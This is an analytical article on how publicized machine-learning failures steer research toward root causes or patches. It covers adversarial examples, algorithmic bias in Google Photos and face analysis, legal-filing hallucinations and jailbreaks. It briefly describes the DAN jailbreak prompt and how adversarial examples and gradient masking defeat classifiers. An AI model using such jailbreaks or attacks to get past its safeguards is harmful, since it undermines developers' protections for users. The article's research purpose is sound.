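# How publicized machine-learning failures shift research between root causes and patches

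## Four failures, and the difference between a cause and a patch

An engineer debugging an ordinary program can usually find the faulty line, because somebody wrote down the rules the program follows. A machine-learning system instead learns its behaviour from examples, and that behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The people who built it may see a failure plainly and still not know what produces it. They can look for the cause, which may take years, or stop the failure from showing, which sometimes takes an afternoon.

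A *publicized failure* is a fault in a machine-learning system that became widely known through the press, a court, an audit or a much-discussed research paper. Publicity draws attention and money to a problem, so it may also draw researchers, who could try either to explain the failure or to suppress it. Nobody has directly measured how a publicized failure affects machine-learning research. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns adversarial examples, algorithmic bias, hallucination and jailbreaks.

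### The four failures

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013). For a picture x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l. The altered pictures shown in the paper look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled every one an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. A network still correctly classified 51% of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that a person can hardly read them, while much smaller tailored changes reduced accuracy to zero.

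Researchers found this failure in a laboratory, not in a product, and publicized it through the paper itself. Deceiving a classifier on purpose was not new. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces that line of research back to 2004.

*Algorithmic bias* is a system's tendency to make errors or impose disadvantages that fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. It drew wide public attention in June 2015, when Google's new Photos app tagged pictures of Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as "gorillas". A year later, a dispute arose over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

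A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, a system trained to generate text. The best-known instance is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in which the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. When the court asked for the opinions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had grown to 2,334 cases by November 2026, though the quarterly number had fallen from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 376 in the third. Charlotin credits the decline largely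 to better models and tools.

Researchers knew about the problem well before the lawyers did. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, found the word used favorably in computer vision in 2000, for programs that filled in missing detail in blurry images. By 2017 researchers were describing machine translations that read fluently but had nothing to do with the original text. After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the term reached a wider audience. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science from before the release. By October 2023 they had collected 333 records with a definition, and the definitions did not agree. Because the word's meaning shifted as it became popular, a count of papers on "hallucination" includes papers that use it in different senses.

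A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A famous early example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. Users shared versions of it on Reddit from December 2022, and news outlets picked it up in February 2023. NIST, the US standards agency, soon discussed DAN in a report. SecurityWeek quoted the security researcher Joseph Thacker as saying the report was clear about mitigation not being a solved problem. A later edition, NIST (2025), pairs its taxonomy of attacks with ways to limit the damage, which it describes as methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences".

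### Causes, mitigations and patches

*Root-cause research* is theoretical or experimental work meant to establish what causes a failure. A *mitigation* is any change meant to make the failure less frequent or less harmful, whether or not anyone understands the cause. A *patch* is a mitigation that suppresses the failure where people saw it but leaves its cause in place.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists. A lawyer who uses it will catch invented cases like those in the *Mata* filing, but Hicks acknowledges that the tool won't catch a real case cited for a point the case does not support. The tool is a patch because the language model still makes both kinds of error as often as before, but it is well worth using.

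### The Google Photos case

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. The app automatically sorted pictures by what was in them. When Alciné complained on Twitter the following month, the Google executive Yonatan Zunger answered quickly. According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger said that Google had already taken steps to prevent a repeat and was also working on "longer-term fixes". Some of these concerned which words to be careful about in photos of people, and others concerned the recognition itself, "eg better recognition of dark-skinned faces". Google therefore had both a patch and a repair in mind from the start.

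Google's patch was to block certain search terms in Google Photos. For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters loaded 40,000 images, many of them of animals, into the app. It found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It also found baboons, gibbons and orangutans, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". A list of blocked words would produce this pattern, but bad image recognition would not, because the pictures are the same whichever word one types. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking the terms.

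The block was still there five years later, when The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) tested photo apps on a much smaller collection of 44 images. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. It had found baboons and orangutans in Wired's test, so the block had apparently grown. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had the same gap, although the 2015 scandal had been Google's. Apple would not comment, but it seems to have adopted the patch in advance because of Google's embarrassment.

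These tests describe the product as it was up to 2023. *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024) announced a new search that takes descriptive queries, along with early access to a conversational version built on Google's Gemini model.

Google said it had also worked on the cause. Its spokesman told The New York Times that the company had worked with experts and widened the range of pictures in its datasets, and that this had improved the technology. There is some outside support for this. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, it did not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas as visual matches, which suggests that the software could recognize one. But a person who had worked at Google told the newspaper that a Nest security camera, in internal testing years after the Photos affair, had mistaken some Black people for animals,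 and that Google fixed the problem before release. The patch makes it very hard to tell from outside whether Google repaired the cause, because with the label gone, users could no longer see whether the app still confused people with apes.

There is still a good argument for the block. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had favoured removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need to search their photos for gorillas, and applying the label to a person is a grave insult. Billions of people use Google's services, so even an error that affects one user in a billion will happen to somebody. This reasoning implies that a company should patch first and investigate afterwards. But Google kept this block in place for too long.

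A root-cause inquiry would have begun by asking, as Alciné asked Google in 2015, what images of what people had gone into the training. Eight years later, two former employees told The New York Times that the training collection held too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release for anyone to notice. Their account is probably at least partly true, but it is recollection, and nobody has published a test of it. Researchers could test it by retraining the same model on a collection with more photos of Black people, keeping everything else fixed, and counting how often it still makes the error. The disappearance of the errors would show that the shortage of photos was the cause, while many remaining errors would mean something else was contributing.

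In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an investigation for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril names two possible causes besides unbalanced data: the people who tagged the training images may have used racist tropes, and the engineers may not have built fairness into what the model was optimizing. Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody can say which it was without an independent audit.

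AlgorithmWatch did manage to run part of an experiment from outside Google. Its staff took pictures of cartoon characters, laid a dark tint over the skin, and ran both versions through Google Vision, an image-labelling service. In most cases, the tint alone changed a human label to an animal one. Because nothing else in the picture had changed, skin tone must have triggered the error. Finding out how the model came to respond to skin tone in that way would require access to the training data. In an earlier test of the same kind, Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", and the same hand under a light tint "tool". Google apologized and restricted the "gun" label to cases where the software was highly certain, which again changed when the label appeared without removing its association with skin tone.

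### Where the line blurs

Google's block is easy to classify as a patch because a list of forbidden words doesn't change how a model recognizes faces. Technical work is often harder to classify.

In *adversarial training*, engineers add adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version of this in 2013, when they had no settled explanation of the failure, and found that it slightly improved a small network's accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy arrived at much the same remedy from a theory. They argued that neural networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum increases by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. An image has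 many pixels, so the increase can be large even though no single pixel changes visibly.

Using the theory, they could make adversarial examples in one quick calculation instead of a slow search, which made it practical to train on large numbers of them. After this training, one network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of similar size left the error between 86% and 90%, which fits the theory, since random shifts mostly cancel out. Sorting papers by technique would put both papers under mitigation and miss that the second one's main claim is about a cause. Even this mitigation is partly a patch, because when the retrained network did misclassify an altered digit, its average confidence was 81.4%.

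Some mitigations turn out to be patches although their inventors hoped for more. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to the input would most increase the error. Certain defences distort the gradient, so these attacks fail and the defence appears to work. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking and point out that there may be just as many harmful inputs as before, which an attacker who knows about the defence can find another way. Like the gorilla block, such a defence hides the failure without removing its cause, but here the researchers may have fooled themselves as well. Readers often can't tell from a paper alone whether the fix it proposes is a patch, so somebody has to attack it again to find out.

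Conversely, an explanation may leave an engineer with nothing to do. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns the standard type of network for images, and the finding is in its title. If most networks of that type have the weakness, a careless choice of training data can't explain it, and there is no obvious next step short of abandoning the type. This is root-cause research in the full sense, but it would be of little use to a company facing an angry public.

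People can also disagree about how far back the root cause lies. In the Photos case, one could stop at the shortage of training images, or ask why nobody noticed it and arrive at the small number of testers. Kayser-Bril goes further back, to the low single-digit share of Black employees in technical roles at Google and Apple and then to two centuries of racist science, and denies that the mislabelling is a bug that anyone can "fix". A machine-learning experiment can test the shortage of images as an explanation by changing the data and training again, but it has no comparable way to test the influence of racist science.

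## How many papers each failure attracted

The simplest way to look for an effect of publicity is to count papers before and after a failure became famous. A *count* is the number of papers on a subject. A *share* is that count divided by the number of papers in a stated group, and the choice of group matters a lot. If a subject goes from 100 papers to 150 while its field doubles in size, its count rises by half but its share of the field falls by a quarter.

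### Adversarial examples

For years, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. The list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a replacement. The replacement covers arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post papers, often months before formal publication. It added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about eight a day.

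Carlini's list averages only 97 papers a month if the count starts with the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in December 2013. That average includes the early years, when few people worked on the subject, so the replacement list's higher average doesn't show that research sped up recently. The replacement list has 226 papers for August 2026, slightly below its average.

The two lists also measure slightly different things. Waseda University trained a text classifier on Carlini's entries to score how likely each new arXiv paper is to belong on his list. In tests on papers held back from training, it scored a listed paper higher than an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. But most new papers have nothing to do with adversarial examples, so even a small error rate can let in dozens of unrelated papers every month.

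The replacement shows every paper that scores at least 40%. Only 77 of the 226 papers for August 2026 score 80% or more, so an 80% cut-off would have reduced that month's count by about two thirds. Some entries are odd, such as one on detecting attacks on website databases and another on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Many others are about jailbreaks or poisoned training data, so research on chatbots keeps the count higher for a failure that researchers first described in image classifiers.

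*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can break published defences, ran its own classifier over arXiv and found just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples. That count dates from March 2025, six months before Carlini's list stopped at 13,697. At 244 papers a month, those six months would account for fewer than half of the roughly 3,700 papers separating the two counts. The rest of the difference presumably comes from different criteria for inclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* then narrowed its collection to 1,652 papers that might propose defences, and finally to 211 that certainly did, came with code and differed enough from one another.

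These numbers show that adversarial examples became a large research subject and have remained one. Neither list counts papers on other topics, so we can't tell whether the subject grew faster than machine learning as a whole.

### The survey of language-model papers

For hallucination and jailbreaks, one survey gives the total number of papers as well as the number on each topic. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks how research on the limitations of large language models changed between January 2022 and March 2025, starting from about 250,000 papers. Most came from four arXiv categories covering language, machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision. The rest, about 18,600, came from peer-reviewed venues, mainly conferences on language processing.

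The team first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords, which left 64,110. A language model, Llama 3.1, then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 on how much it discussed the limitations of language models. To check this step, the team had rated 445 papers by hand, and the model's ratings agreed with the human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with one another. Papers rated 3 or higher counted as limitation papers, and there were 14,648 of them, including 12,261 from arXiv.

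The keyword list slightly favours some failures. It includes "hallucination" and "jailbreak" but no word for bias or fairness, so it captured papers on bias only if they used another listed term. The effect is probably small, because most papers on bias in language models would contain "language models", which is on the list.

Kostikova and colleagues sorted the limitation papers by topic using two methods. HDBSCAN represents each paper's description of a limitation as a point in space, with similar descriptions close together, and groups dense clusters of points. It assigns each paper to at most one cluster. LlooM uses a language model to propose topics and then check each paper against every topic. A paper on invented medical facts that harm one ethnic group could count under both hallucination and bias. The arXiv papers averaged 1.8 topics each.

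LlooM's results for three of the topics, as shares of all arXiv papers on language models, were:

| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 1.28% | 4.14% | 4.64% | 4.40% |
| Security risks, including jailbreaks | 1.04% | 2.74% | 3.78% | 3.68% |
| Bias and fairness | 3.73% | 4.14% | 4.25% | 4.12% |

Hallucination's share rose 223% in 2023 and security's rose 163%, the two largest increases among fifteen topics. The median increase was 48%, for difficulty with long texts. Both hallucination and security had recent, famous failures, so their growth is the best evidence in the counts for an effect of publicity. Bias, which had been in the news for much longer, rose only 11%.

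Hallucination's share of peer-reviewed papers rose more gradually, from 3.2% in 2022 to 5.2% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2024. Some delay is natural, since conference papers have to pass review before they are published.

### How the denominator changes the answer

HDBSCAN gives a much larger increase for hallucination on arXiv in 2023, 867%, from a share of 0.03% to 0.29%. The survey labels these as shares of language-model papers, but they match its topic totals only as shares of all the arXiv papers it collected. In that case, they represent roughly 16 papers in 2022 and 190 in 2023.

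The number of hallucination papers therefore grew about twelvefold in a year. Their share of all the arXiv papers collected grew almost tenfold, since the whole collection also grew. The ratio of hallucination papers to arXiv papers that passed the keyword filter rose roughly fivefold, since the number that passed more than doubled, from 5,726 to 13,361.

In early 2022, about one language-model paper in ten focused on limitations, and by 2025 about one in three did, so nearly every limitation became more visible. The narrowest denominator is limitation papers alone, and the two methods give different results on whether hallucination's share of those papers grew.

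Kostikova and colleagues tested for a trend by comparing each quarter with every later quarter and counting how often the later share was higher. Their thirteen quarters make 78 pairs. The statistic they report for HDBSCAN corresponds to a higher later share in 59 pairs. If the quarters were in random order, a trend at least this consistent in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time, so the result is statistically significant. The statistic for LlooM corresponds to 54 pairs, only five fewer, but a trend that consistent would occur by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

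Whether each result is statistically significant matters little here. Both methods found an upward tendency, and fewer than half of the arXiv papers that either method assigned to hallucination were assigned to it by both. The test is also poorly suited to this purpose because it detects steady movement in one direction, whereas a famous failure might well cause a sudden jump and then a plateau. Kostikova and colleagues describe hallucination's path much like this and point out that the test can miss such a pattern.

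For bias, the two methods disagree in the opposite direction. Under LlooM, bias's share of arXiv limitation papers had a statistically significant fall, from a peak near 25% to about 13%. Under HDBSCAN, it fell from 23% to 17%, which could easily be chance. The methods counted different papers as bias papers. LlooM's definition included misinformation, while only 41% of the papers in HDBSCAN's arXiv bias cluster had "bias" as a keyword, and many of the others seem to be about unstable or unreliable answers.

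Research on bias in language models grew even if its share of limitation papers fell. HDBSCAN's yearly figures imply about 90 arXiv papers on bias in 2022 and about 1,170 in 2024, a thirteenfold increase. If the share did fall, it was because research on other limitations grew even faster. Bias papers' share of all language-model papers rose slightly over the same years.

### Fairness papers since 2015

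The survey starts in 2022, too late to show what happened after the Google Photos and COMPAS affairs of 2015 and 2016. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, assembled a collection that goes back further. They searched five databases for combinations of terms such as "bias", "decision-making" and "artificial intelligence", added papers from the main conference on fairness, followed citations to find more, and screened the results by hand. This left 692 papers, all but one from 2015 or later.

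The number of papers per year grew gradually to 53 in 2021 and then jumped, reaching 145 in 2023, 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The collection covers only part of 2026 and includes 32 papers from that year. It has fewer papers from 2015 through 2020 combined than from 2025 alone.

Growth was slow after the scandals of 2015 and 2016, so if they caused a surge in papers, it came much later. They may still have had some effect, because new subjects need time to acquire students, conferences and funding, and early papers may have led to later ones. But the collection contains almost nothing from before 2015, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the years that followed.

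Shrestha and colleagues connect the jump after 2021 with the spread of large language models. The jump came from two of their five subject areas, general fairness methods and language models, while the number of papers on fairness in health care stayed steady. They infer that events within an area affect how much researchers publish on it. This inference seems reasonable, but the event they mean is the adoption of a technology, and they did not test whether any particular failure affected the number of papers.

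The numbers also depend heavily on the screening. For *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) searched one database for computer-science papers containing the words "software" and "fairness" and got 1,722 results. Reading titles and abstracts reduced these to 305. Applying further criteria, including a minimum length of eight pages, and searching through citations brought the total to 95. Any of the three figures is a defensible count of papers on software fairness, depending on how strict the count is meant to be.

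The 692 fairness papers and the 13,697 papers on adversarial examples were collected differently, so the counts don't show that adversarial examples attracted twenty times as much work. Carlini tried to list every paper on adversarial examples, while Shrestha and colleagues selected a collection of fairness papers that they could sort by hand.

### What else happened at the same time

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the biggest obstacle to reading these counts as effects of publicity. Within months, millions of people were using a system that hallucinated and could be jailbroken. Researchers had a new system to study and a practical reason to study those two faults. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots had the same reason. These changes could have produced the increases of 2023 even if no newspaper had reported a chatbot's mistakes.

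The dates don't help much in showing which failures attracted papers. Kostikova and colleagues place the turning point in the second quarter of 2023, after which most topics settled down or grew steadily. The penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* came only in the last days of that quarter. Since a paper usually takes months to write, the case can't explain the research already appearing in spring, though it may have encouraged some later work. The timing of the DAN jailbreak fits better, because it was in the news by February. But Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in the same few months, and LLaMA gave researchers a model they could run and examine themselves. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on safeguards at conferences also grew as companies deployed chat models.

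The survey's security category is broader than the jailbreaks that made the topic famous. It also covers hidden backdoors, leaks of private data and other weaknesses. In the version of this category produced by HDBSCAN clustering, "jailbreak" was a keyword for only 16% of the arXiv papers. In the peer-reviewed collection, security's share of limitation papers peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Someone looking only for a rise after a publicized jailbreak would miss this peak, though it rests on too few papers to support a conclusion.

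The growth of the whole field is easier to correct for, although many published counts omit this correction. The four arXiv categories in the survey received 52,642 papers in 2022, 66,179 in 2023 and 85,645 in 2024, so a subject with a constant share of those papers would have grown 63% in two years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists increased academic attention to responsible AI among its highlights, because the number of such papers at leading conferences rose 28.8% between 2023 and 2024, from 992 to 1,278. The four arXiv categories grew 29.4% in the same year. The comparison is rough because conferences and arXiv contain different sets of papers, but it suggests that responsible AI may have grown only about as fast as the field.

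The fairness collection looks even weaker by this standard. Its yearly paper count rose 6% from 2023 to 2024, about a fifth of the arXiv categories' growth rate. This agrees with the survey's finding that bias became less prominent among limitation papers, though a hand-picked collection is an unreliable measure of growth.

Changing vocabulary is the hardest problem to correct for. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) looked for papers on language models that write plausible but faulty programs. It searched for "factual inconsistency" and "faithfulness" as well as "hallucination", because researchers use these terms for overlapping problems. It found 5 papers from 2023, 20 from 2024 and 13 from 2025 up to late May. A search for "hallucination" alone would miss researchers who studied the problem under another name. If they later adopted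 the fashionable word, the search would count their old subject as new.

Part of the gap between the survey's two figures for 2023 may come from researchers adopting the word "hallucination" for a problem they already studied. LlooM looked for any mention of inaccurate or fabricated output, which a paper from early 2022 could include without using the word. The word was a keyword for 95% of the papers in HDBSCAN's cluster. HDBSCAN, which depended more on the word, found fewer papers in 2022 and a steeper rise afterwards, as one would expect if some researchers had only changed their terms. Nobody has checked how many did. Reading a sample of papers from 2021 and 2022 in full, and classifying them by the problem studied regardless of terminology, would give a fair idea.

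Fairness has a similar history. Nepomuceno and Petrillo date the first studies that use terms like "software fairness" to around 2017, but they trace worries about unfair automated decisions in banking and criminal justice to the 1960s and 1970s. A count of papers that use the modern term will therefore start near zero, and research on the subject will appear to have begun just after a well-known scandal.

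## Comparisons that try to isolate the effect of publicity

To measure the effect of publicity, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually compare the publicized case with a similar group that did not receive the publicity. In machine learning, the closest available comparison involves commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman.

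### Three companies named, two not

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii's Face++ brand. Because lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing test collection and 86% of another, they built a more balanced one from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the three darkest counted as "darker". The products were wrong on 6% to 12% of all the photos, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

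The companies received the results privately on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported on the study on 9 February 2018, with a link to the paper, which named all three. That August, Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test again on the three products and on two that the original study had not covered, from Amazon and a small company called Kairos. These were the error rates for the groups with the most and the fewest errors in the re-test:

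| Product | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Lighter men, May 2017 | Lighter men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |

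In 2018, the two companies that had not been named performed much as the named ones had in 2017, and their overall error rates (6.6% for Kairos and 8.7% for Amazon) fell within the range of the 2017 results. This suggests but does not prove that the named companies would have stayed in that range if nobody had named them.

But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have improved just as fast from a worse start, or they may always have been worse. Both companies were also exposed to the publicity. Buolamwini and Raji chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because of news that police were using its face recognition.

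Accuracy improved most for darker women, but this does not prove that the companies were targeting them. The products already made almost no errors on lighter men, so any general improvement would have helped darker women most. Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Naming the companies very probably sped up the repairs.

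Besides facing press coverage, the companies had received the results privately seven weeks before the newspaper story. IBM had an improved version to show when the study became public, so at least some of its work must have begun before the coverage. IBM may have acted on the private warning alone or because it expected bad press, and the comparison can't separate the two.

The cause of the errors remained uncertain, but Buolamwini and Gebru ruled out photo quality as the explanation. Photos from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones, but South Africa's were comparable in quality to the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. On those 437 South African photos alone, Microsoft's product got 23.8% of the darker women wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru still warned that skin colour might not be fully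 responsible, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training photos.

After the re-test, outsiders still didn't know which explanation was right. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data, so they probably added more varied photos. But they did not publish enough detail for anyone to separate the effect of new photos from that of new training methods. The companies' engineers may have found the cause, but other researchers could not check or build on their findings.

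It is also unclear whether the improvement extended beyond the test photos. The companies never received the photos, which makes it less likely that they simply trained on them, but the paper explained how to assemble the collection from public websites, so a company could have rebuilt it. IBM's own version of the test, which counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 17%.

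All these numbers measure products. We can infer from them that companies fixed a publicized fault within about seven months, and perhaps that they moved engineers onto it, but not whether university or company researchers changed what they studied. There is some evidence of an effect on research. IBM built a new collection of faces, Diversity in Faces, in response to the audit, though it took the photos from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* puts the paper's citations at more than 3,400. But a citation shows only that a researcher knew of the paper, and many of those researchers might have worked on bias anyway.

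### Evidence from other sciences

A newspaper strike in 1978 gave researchers an unusually clean way to separate the effect of press coverage from the importance of the work covered. Medical papers that The New York Times reports on may attract more citations simply because its journalists pick important papers. During the strike, the journalists kept marking articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as worth covering, but readers never saw the stories. Phillips and colleagues compared those articles with ones the newspaper had not marked. According to a UC San Diego news release on the study, the result ruled out the theory that the chosen articles would have drawn the same attention without coverage. So coverage itself can direct scientists' attention, although citing a paper is a much smaller commitment than changing one's research subject.

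The closest study of a publicized technology failure is Galasso and Luo (2019), *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*. News coverage of accidents in which CT scanners had given patients too much radiation began in October 2009 and then rose sharply, so Galasso and Luo dated the shock from 2010. They examined patents for radiation-based diagnostic devices and the products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale. In the published version, they report that the increased perception of risk led companies to develop more risk-reducing technologies and release more new products.

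This is good evidence that a scandal can redirect technical work, but weaker evidence about the effect of publicity alone, because the FDA also reacted. After the scandal, its approval times for radiation devices rose substantially relative to those for other devices. A manufacturer might have worked on safer scanners because patients were afraid, or because it expected harder questions from the FDA.

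Miao and Popp (2013), in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, had many more events to work with. They followed patents in up to 30 countries over about 25 years and asked whether earthquakes, floods and droughts led to more inventions that protect people from them. Their model has roughly this form:

log(expected patents in country i, year t) = β₀D(i,t) + β₁D(i,t−1) + … + β₅D(i,t−5) + controls + country effect + year effect

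D is the damage from disasters, in deaths or dollars, and each β measures how strongly patents respond to damage a given number of years earlier. The country effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Japan's position on a fault line, and the year effect accounts for anything that changes patenting everywhere at once. The controls include income and the country's total number of patents.

Damage also depends on earlier inventions, because a country with sturdier buildings loses fewer people in the same earthquake. Miao and Popp therefore ran a second version of their analysis that used the physical strength of the event to predict the damage. Inventions don't affect an earthquake's magnitude, so this version comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It worked well for earthquakes but poorly for droughts and flood deaths, where their weather measures predicted the damage only weakly.

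An additional 1,000 earthquake deaths raised patents on earthquake-resistant buildings by a little over 1% in the same year and by 19% to 24% over the six years starting with that year. Patents on earthquake detection also rose quickly, but there was no significant increase over the full six years. Miao and Popp suggest that stricter building codes after a disaster may have sustained demand for better buildings. An additional 1,000 flood deaths raised patents on flood control by 88% over six years.

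Miao and Popp's results for disasters abroad are the most relevant here because inventors usually learn about them from the news, which makes them closer to a case of publicity without direct experience. Foreign floods and droughts raised patenting, but by much less than domestic ones. After foreign earthquakes, patents on earthquake-resistant buildings fell. Miao and Popp could not rule out that this decline was a statistical artifact, since they had to omit year effects to include disasters worldwide. When they restored the year effects and looked only at disasters on the same continent, both the decline and the response to foreign droughts mostly disappeared.

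If machine-learning companies behave like these inventors, a company whose own product fails in public should respond much more strongly than its competitors. The *Gender Shades* re-test fits this pattern, but Apple's apparent adoption of Google's gorilla block does not, perhaps because a block is so easy to add that even a slight fear of embarrassment is enough to prompt one.

Keding and Ritterrath (2025), in *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, also found an effect of direct experience. They linked the patents of French and German inventors to survey answers and disaster records. Inventors whom a disaster had personally affected later produced 8.2% more green patents, while their other patenting did not change. Most of the increase came from technologies that reduce emissions, which act on a cause of climate change, whereas a flood barrier only limits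 the damage. Miao and Popp counted only protective technologies, so their study could not have detected a shift towards causes, such as more research on how earthquakes start. A study of machine learning that counted only proposed fixes would also miss a shift towards research on root causes.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed what far more researchers worked on than any of these events did. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2021) scored biomedical topics by how closely they were related to the disease. It then used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. Topics related to COVID-19 became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals. This result reflects editors' choices as well as researchers', and it doesn't separate the effect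 of news about the pandemic from the effects of the pandemic itself, including deaths and emergency grants.

Hill and colleagues, in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers have, including when they move to an urgent subject such as COVID-19. A publicized failure might therefore attract many papers without improving understanding to the same degree, particularly if newcomers lack the expertise to explain it. An anonymous evaluation of the paper (2025) raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and criticizes the study for paying too little attention to the benefits of changing subject. Those benefits could be large in machine learning, where a newcomer from statistics or security may recognize a problem that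 the field has overlooked.

### Where press attention went

Comparing publicity with research requires a record of the publicity, such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harms and near-harms from AI. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) groups the database's reports by how similar their text is. The few reports from 2015 and 2016 mostly concerned racist and sexist search results, along with robots and self-driving cars. By 2019, journalists were writing less about robot accidents and more about systems with wide social effects, such as crime-prediction software. By January 2022, many reports covered bias in education, law and health care, though self-driving cars were still the most prominent group. Reports on ChatGPT and other generative systems increased greatly in 2023.

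Press interest in bias broadened between 2017 and 2021, just before the jump in fairness papers that Shrestha and colleagues found. This order is weak evidence that publicity caused the jump, because the jump also coincided with the spread of language models, and any two rising trends will line up at some delay. The incident database is also incomplete, and Chen and colleagues attribute its 2022 dip to how staff collected reports, not to a real decline in incidents.

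The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor of news reports. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted them into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. This last group would be especially useful for research on publicity, because a sudden burst of coverage is easier to distinguish from the steady growth of the field. Neither analysis matched its coverage data to research papers, and nobody else appears to have published such a match.

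### A test for machine learning

The missing study would combine the incident records with the kind of model that Miao and Popp used. A team would choose a few dozen failures that became public on known dates and match each with a control, a fault of similar severity in a similar system that researchers documented at about the same time but the press ignored. The team would count papers on every fault month by month, from a few years before the publicity to several years after, and would need to identify them by the problem they study, not by keywords.

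The model would have a fixed effect for each fault and another for each month:

log(expected papers on fault f in month t) = fault effect + month effect + Σ bₖ × publicity(f, t−k)

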